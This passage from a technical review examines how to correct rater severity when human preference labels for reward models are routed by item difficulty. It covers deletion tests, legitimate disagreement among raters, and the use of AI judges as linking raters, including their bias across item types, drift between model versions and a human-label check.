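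2. Keep only the labels from the tier that would have received each item, plus a chosen number of shared items.
3. Correct the remaining labels without using the deleted ones.
4. Compare the corrected scores with the averages over all raters.
5. Train reward models on the full, routed and corrected labels, and test them on new items that both tiers labeled.

The researcher should also run steps 4 and 5 with the same number of labels assigned at random, to measure how much error comes from having fewer labels. Repeating the test with no shared items is a useful control, because a correction that seems to work there must be relying on an assumption that happens to suit the data. Other versions of the test could route items by the first score, or by something the correction method can't access.

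None of these studies of AI ratings ran this test. Raj held out scores, but not by difficulty, and Niu and colleagues analyzed crossed data without simulating a router. Primi and colleagues deleted ratings from crossed data, but by rotation rather than by difficulty. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar came close, but their reward models didn't have to estimate anything about the raters.

The data for the first four steps already exist. In the full DICES set, 123 raters all judged the same 350 conversations, and PluriHarms would also be suitable. Both probably have too few items to train a useful reward model, and their ratings measure harm rather than which answer is better. A new set of 5,000 preference pairs with ten raters each would take 50,000 labels, less than half the number that went into HelpSteer3-Preference.

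Deletion can't reproduce every effect of routing. A rater who reads only terrible answers for a month may start to accept mediocre ones, and raters who worked through a mixed set never had that experience.

### When raters disagree for good reasons

Some researchers object to treating differences between raters as errors. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the term "annotator bias" because hate speech has no agreed true label for a rater to deviate from. Black raters may recognize insults that others miss, and a correction that pulled their ratings toward the average would discard that knowledge. Niu and colleagues similarly argue that the five DICES raters may have had legitimately different views of harm.

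The objection applies especially to CrowdBT and am-ELO, which would treat a person who sincerely prefers what most people dislike the same way as a vandal. CrowdBT ignores a rater whose η is 0.5 and reverses the choices of one whose η is near zero. Liu and colleagues, who introduced am-ELO, propose warning or excluding voters with negative abilities.

However, leaving routed labels uncorrected doesn't protect minority views. If specialists label all the medical prompts, their values shape every medical answer, and crowd workers who disagree have no influence on those answers. Nobody chose this division of influence, which results from a routing rule meant to save expert time.

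After estimating rater terms, a team still has to choose whose preferences the reward model should represent, and averaging across raters is only one option. Suppose preference for caution is 1 for each of four specialists and 0 for each of 16 crowd workers. The combined preference is 0.2 if every person counts equally, 0.5 if the two groups count equally, and 1 if only the specialists count. The team can make this choice openly only if it can estimate what each group prefers on the same kind of prompt.

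A correction could also keep several answers. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) discusses earlier work in which one rater likes short texts and another likes long ones, so a single model can misrepresent both. Fitting one model per rater worked on synthetic data, but nobody had shown that it works on larger problems. Replacing individuals with demographic groups would require fewer labels, but Raj tested six characteristics of PRISM's raters and found only one reliable link, between gender and generosity, which explained 1.8% of the variance.

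Some differences between raters are plainly errors, and a team can look for them without judging anyone's values. If a rater's choice changes when the two answers swap places, the rater is responding to position. If a rater approves a medicine dose that is ten times too high, the team can confirm the error in a reference book. Sachdeva and colleagues say that not every difference between raters deserves respect, and give ratings that favor white supremacy as an example. Rejecting those ratings is a moral judgment, which the team can't get from a severity estimate.

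## AI judges as raters common to all items

A language model can score every item in a dataset cheaply. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, paid about $460 for 110,571 model calls to grade essays. At that price, scoring 10,000 items once costs about $42. An AI judge that scores everything has items in common with every human rater, so it connects human raters who share no items with each other.

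### The algebra of a common judge

In the two-rater example, A scored only easy items (average 6.0) and B only hard ones (average 4.0). Now add a judge J that scores both kinds and averages 5.8 on the easy items and 4.3 on the hard ones. If the additive model holds for the judge too, then

6.0 − 5.8 = s(J) − s(A) = 0.2
4.0 − 4.3 = s(J) − s(B) = −0.3.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives s(B) − s(A) = 0.5, the same result as with shared items. The judge's severity cancels, so it doesn't affect this difference.

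Suppose instead that J is 0.5 points too generous on hard items and averages 4.8 on them. The second line becomes −0.8, and the estimated gap is 1.0, twice the true one. If g is the judge's extra generosity on a type of item, then

estimated gap = s(B) − s(A) + g(hard) − g(easy).

The judge's error passes in full into the estimated severity gap, and from there into the corrected scores:

| Judge's extra generosity on hard items | Judge's average on hard items | Estimated extra severity of B | Hard items' average after correcting B |
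|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| −0.5 | 3.8 | 0 | 4.0 |

After the correction, the gap between easy and hard items is 1.5, 1.0 or 2.0 points, which in each row equals the gap in the judge's own scores. B's scores still help rank the hard items among themselves, but the comparison between hard and easy items depends only on the judge's scores.

Scoring more items makes the estimated gap between raters more precise but doesn't remove its bias. With 500 items per rater, and noise with a standard deviation of one point in both human and AI scores, the standard error of the gap is 0.09, less than half that of a human linking set of 50 items. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.82 to 1.18 and excludes the true gap of 0.5. The design also looks well connected (λ₂ is 1), and fit statistics again won't reveal the bias. Averaging over many specialists doesn't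 help either, since the bias is the same for everyone who labels only hard items.

Less strict routing reduces the error. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.4 if 10% of A's items and 90% of B's are hard, and it disappears if A and B have the same mix of easy and hard items.

Whether a judge can link human raters therefore depends on how constant its bias is across item types. Several 2026 studies have evidence on this, although none used a judge for that purpose.

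### Hate speech aimed at different groups

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine language models on a scale set by human raters. They used the same collection of social media comments as Sachdeva and colleagues' earlier study of raters' identities. People had answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from its general sentiment to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the many-facet Rasch model to these human ratings, fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the resulting values, and then estimated each language model's severity. A more severe rater here is less likely to call a given comment hateful.

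On 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each, all nine models were less severe than the median human. Their severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Given the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. A constant difference like this would cancel in a link.

However, the models' severities varied with the group a comment targeted. Sachdeva and Boudol had the models rate 5,990 comments that targeted 14 identity groups, and added a term for each of the 126 combinations of model and group. Of these terms, 82 were significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. If one human team labeled the comments about Muslims and another labeled those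 about gay people, most of these models would make the first team look too slow to recognize hate speech.

With so many comments, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so we can't infer from the count how large the errors would be. The terms also measure differences from human ratings, so some may reflect human raters who take hatred of certain groups less seriously.

Severity also changed with the question, and the change was significant in 30 of 90 model-question combinations. All nine models called comments hate speech more readily than predicted, but they were mostly less ready to call them dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. About 88% of both people and models considered one comment about disabled people violent, but 75% of people and 11% of models considered it genocidal. A pipeline that asks about helpfulness on some items and harmlessness on others could have the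 same problem.

The prompt also affects a judge's severity. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly more severe, meaning that their odds of giving the more hateful of two neighboring ratings fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. A team that uses a judge as a link should therefore give it the same prompt for every item.

AI judges can rank items well without providing a good link. A scale built from the models' ratings alone ordered the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the same ratings contained the differences between target groups.

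### Essay topics, quality and language

Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses before collecting data, then had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays from four tasks. Each judge scored each essay three times.

On the Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, the most generous judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below. All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so comparing only correlations would not reveal the 219-point spread in severity.

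The crossed design also let Sunkavalli separate a judge's overall severity from its extra severity on particular topics and essays:

| Source of variation in the scores | Share of total variance | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall severity | 16.7% | 64 |
| Judge's extra severity on a topic | 1.0% | 16 |
| Judge's extra severity on a single essay | 14.3% | 59 |
| Differences between repeated scores | 7.8% | 43 |

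The small topic effect is the best evidence so far that a judge can link two human raters who score different topics. The link's error is then the difference between two topic effects, which has a standard deviation of about 22 points. That would be 0.13 points on a scale from 1 to 7. However, the eight topics came from one exam with one set of instructions, and they probably differed much less than easy and hard questions for a chatbot do.

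The effect for single essays averages out over many essays unless it depends on a feature that also determines routing, as quality may. The judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points higher than humans did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this pattern is an artifact of sorting essays by noisy human scores, like the false severity gap on escalated items.

To avoid the artifact, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judges with a second human rater. In two of the four tasks, all 11 judges still became harsher relative to the second rater as essay quality rose. The third task showed no such pattern, and in the fourth it was mostly reversed. Hard questions tend to get worse answers, so a judge that is too generous to weak work would make B look too harsh, as in the two-rater example. Since the pattern differs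 between tasks, a team has to measure it on its own items.

The judges' severity relative to humans also changed between the Portuguese and English essays, by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of human scores. The two sets differed in many ways besides language, and the scoring instructions alone could have a similar effect. Asking for one overall score on the Portuguese essays, instead of five separate ones, moved severity by −0.79 to +0.41. It is therefore doubtful that an AI judge could link the English and multilingual raters of HelpSteer3-Preference.

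Another possible problem is halo, the tendency of an overall impression to influence scores on separate criteria. A judge's bias about an answer's style could therefore affect its accuracy scores. Sunkavalli's planned comparison, which used different essays for judges and humans, suggested that the judges showed at least as much halo as trained raters. In a later check on the same essays and criteria, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo, lowering the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16.

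### Summaries that people and models find hard to rate

Even a judge with no bias toward any type of item may be less reliable on some items than on others. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied this with 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 language models had rated every summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The team fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the language models' ratings. For each summary and criterion, they measured how far the ratings were from the corresponding Rasch model's predictions. They call the average of these distances "residual hardness".

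The two fits' estimates of summary quality were moderately correlated (0.37), but their estimates of how hard each rating was to predict were barely correlated (0.15). When the team kept only the three human experts and the seven largest language models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still only 0.09 for hardness. Hardness was above the group's median for 75% of the models' consistency ratings and 51% of the human ones. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the models and 57% for people. A router that predicts where people will disagree would therefore poorly predict where an AI judge is unreliable.

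Residual hardness can't show whether a judge's bias is constant, because it doesn't measure the direction of each error. Ratings that scatter widely around the right value can have the same hardness as ratings that are all too high. As with human raters, a bias that all 17 models share on every criterion would look like a difference in quality. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so consistency may be easier for stronger judges to rate.

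### Shared criteria as the link

A judge that compares answers to the same prompt has no common scale across prompts, for the same reason that preference pairs can't tell us whether a medical answer is better than a cooking answer. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, addressed this for search results. Their judge first compared the documents found for one query, which gave each document a relative score θ. It then answered the same five yes-or-no questions about every document, from whether the topic was related to whether the treatment was thorough. The probability of a yes to question c for query j is

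σ(γ(c) × (τ(j) × θ + α(j) − β(c))).

Here β(c) is the question's difficulty and γ(c) is how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones. Both are the same for all queries. The shift α(j) and the stretch τ(j) put each query's relative scores on the common scale, so the five questions serve as a linking set.

For the middle 90% of queries, the stretch ranged from 0.86 to 2.72. A one-point lead in the relative scores could therefore mean three times as much on one query as on another. This is direct evidence that the strength of a judge's raw preferences varies between queries, much as the consistency of human raters varies.

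Calibration improved comparisons between queries, raising the rank correlation between a query's average judge score and its average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80. The 46 people who graded the documents did not see the judge's scores. Their questions were designed to resemble the judge's, which probably increased the agreement.

The method assumes that the questions are equally strict on every query. To test this, Schmidt and colleagues estimated the questions' difficulty and sharpness on all datasets but one and used them to predict the judge's answers on the remaining one. The prediction error was 61% lower than when they used each question's average pass rate. But they still fitted α and τ to the new queries. If the judge's answers to all five questions are too lenient on medical queries, α rises and the medical documents look more relevant, while the model fits just as well. Only outside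 evidence, such as the human grades, can reveal that error. Schmidt and colleagues suggest using shared criteria to compare chatbot answers across prompts, but they haven't tested this.

### AltRA-Test

Before relying on a judge, a team may want to know whether it rates about as well as a person. Earlier tests required the same people to label every item, which is rare in routed data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published in November, removed this requirement. Their test needs at least three human labels per item but no rater IDs:

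1. Draw a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each.
2. Make a copy in which the judge's label replaces one of the three.
3. Calculate the agreement among the three labels in both versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.
4. Repeat many times. The judge passes if, in at least about 95% of the samples, agreement in the mixed version is no more than a small margin below the human agreement.

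The mixed panel's agreement may fall below human agreement by at most a tenth of the distance between human agreement and 1. If people agree at 0.20, the panel may fall to 0.12, but if they agree at 0.90, it may fall only to 0.89. About 100 items are often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt. On a set of images with known labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

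A judge that passes this test can still be an unsafe link. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, with the same qualities as in the two-rater example, and quality varies within each type with a standard deviation of 1. The human raters are equally severe, with noise of 1 point. The judge is 0.5 points too generous on hard items, but its noise is 0.8 points. If we treat the scores as numbers, agreement is 0.61 with or without the judge, because its lower noise offsets its bias. The judge would pass but still shift the estimated severity of every rater on the hard route by half a point. Testing the hard items alone wouldn't help, since agreement there is 0.50 with or without the judge.

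The test also can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with the human raters, and it can hide poor agreement with a particular group of raters. On DICES-350, the set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. Only one model passed in every one of 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

### When the judge changes

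A link over time also requires the judge's severity to stay the same. Suppose A worked in January and B in June, and the provider updated the judge in between. The estimated gap is then

s(B) − s(A) + s(old judge) − s(new judge),

so a harsher new version makes B look more generous. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of versions on the same Portuguese essays:

| Old and new version | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
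|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A drop of 133 points corresponds to 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 7. In the two-rater example, it would make B, who is 0.5 points more severe than the other rater, appear 0.3 points more generous. The direction of the change is hard to predict. Sachdeva and Boudol found that more capable models tended to be more severe about hate speech, but the essay judges changed in both directions, even within the Claude Sonnet series.

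The simplest protection is to keep using one fixed version, but providers don't always allow this. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study. A team can instead have the new version rescore all the old items, which restores a single common judge at little cost.

The team can check whether an update has changed the judge's scoring by having the new version score a fixed set of items that the old version has already scored. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point change needed about 100. The set should contain every type of item, and the team should compare the versions on each type separately, because an update that raises scores on easy items and lowers them on hard ones could leave the overall average unchanged.

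### Checking the judge with a few human labels

Human raters who label both types of item can reveal the judge's bias. In the example with the overgenerous judge, suppose A also scores a random sample of hard items. A averages 4.5 on them and the judge averages 4.8. A is 0.2 points above the judge on easy items and 0.3 below it on hard ones, so the judge is 0.5 points more generous on hard items than on easy ones. Subtracting this from the estimated gap of 1.0 gives the correct gap of 0.5.

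With only two raters, the judge adds little, because the hard items that A scored already link A to B. The judge is more useful with many raters, because they can all help estimate its bias. Suppose ten of the 20 raters label only easy items and ten label only hard ones, with 500 items each. If every rater also scores ten random items of the other type, the 200 extra labels measure the judge's bias with a standard error of 0.10. After correction for this bias, the severity gap between any two raters on different routes has a standard error of about 0.13. The linking set of 50 items required 950 extra human labels and gave a standard error of 0.20.

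This saving requires the judge's bias to be about the same for all items within a type, and the human raters to apply the same standard, on average, to both types. If every human rater is half a point too harsh on hard items, that difference will wrongly appear as judge bias.

Plotting the differences between human and AI scores against the judge's scores can help check the first assumption. Sunkavalli's results suggest that a constant correction often leaves a lot of error. Adjusting each judge by its average difference from human scores on ten essays reduced the typical error on new essays from 191 points to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it only to 160. Most of the remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays, and some of it from noise in the human scores.

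The human scores in such a set remain useful after the judge is updated. Once the new version has scored the same items, the team can estimate its bias on each item type without collecting more human labels.
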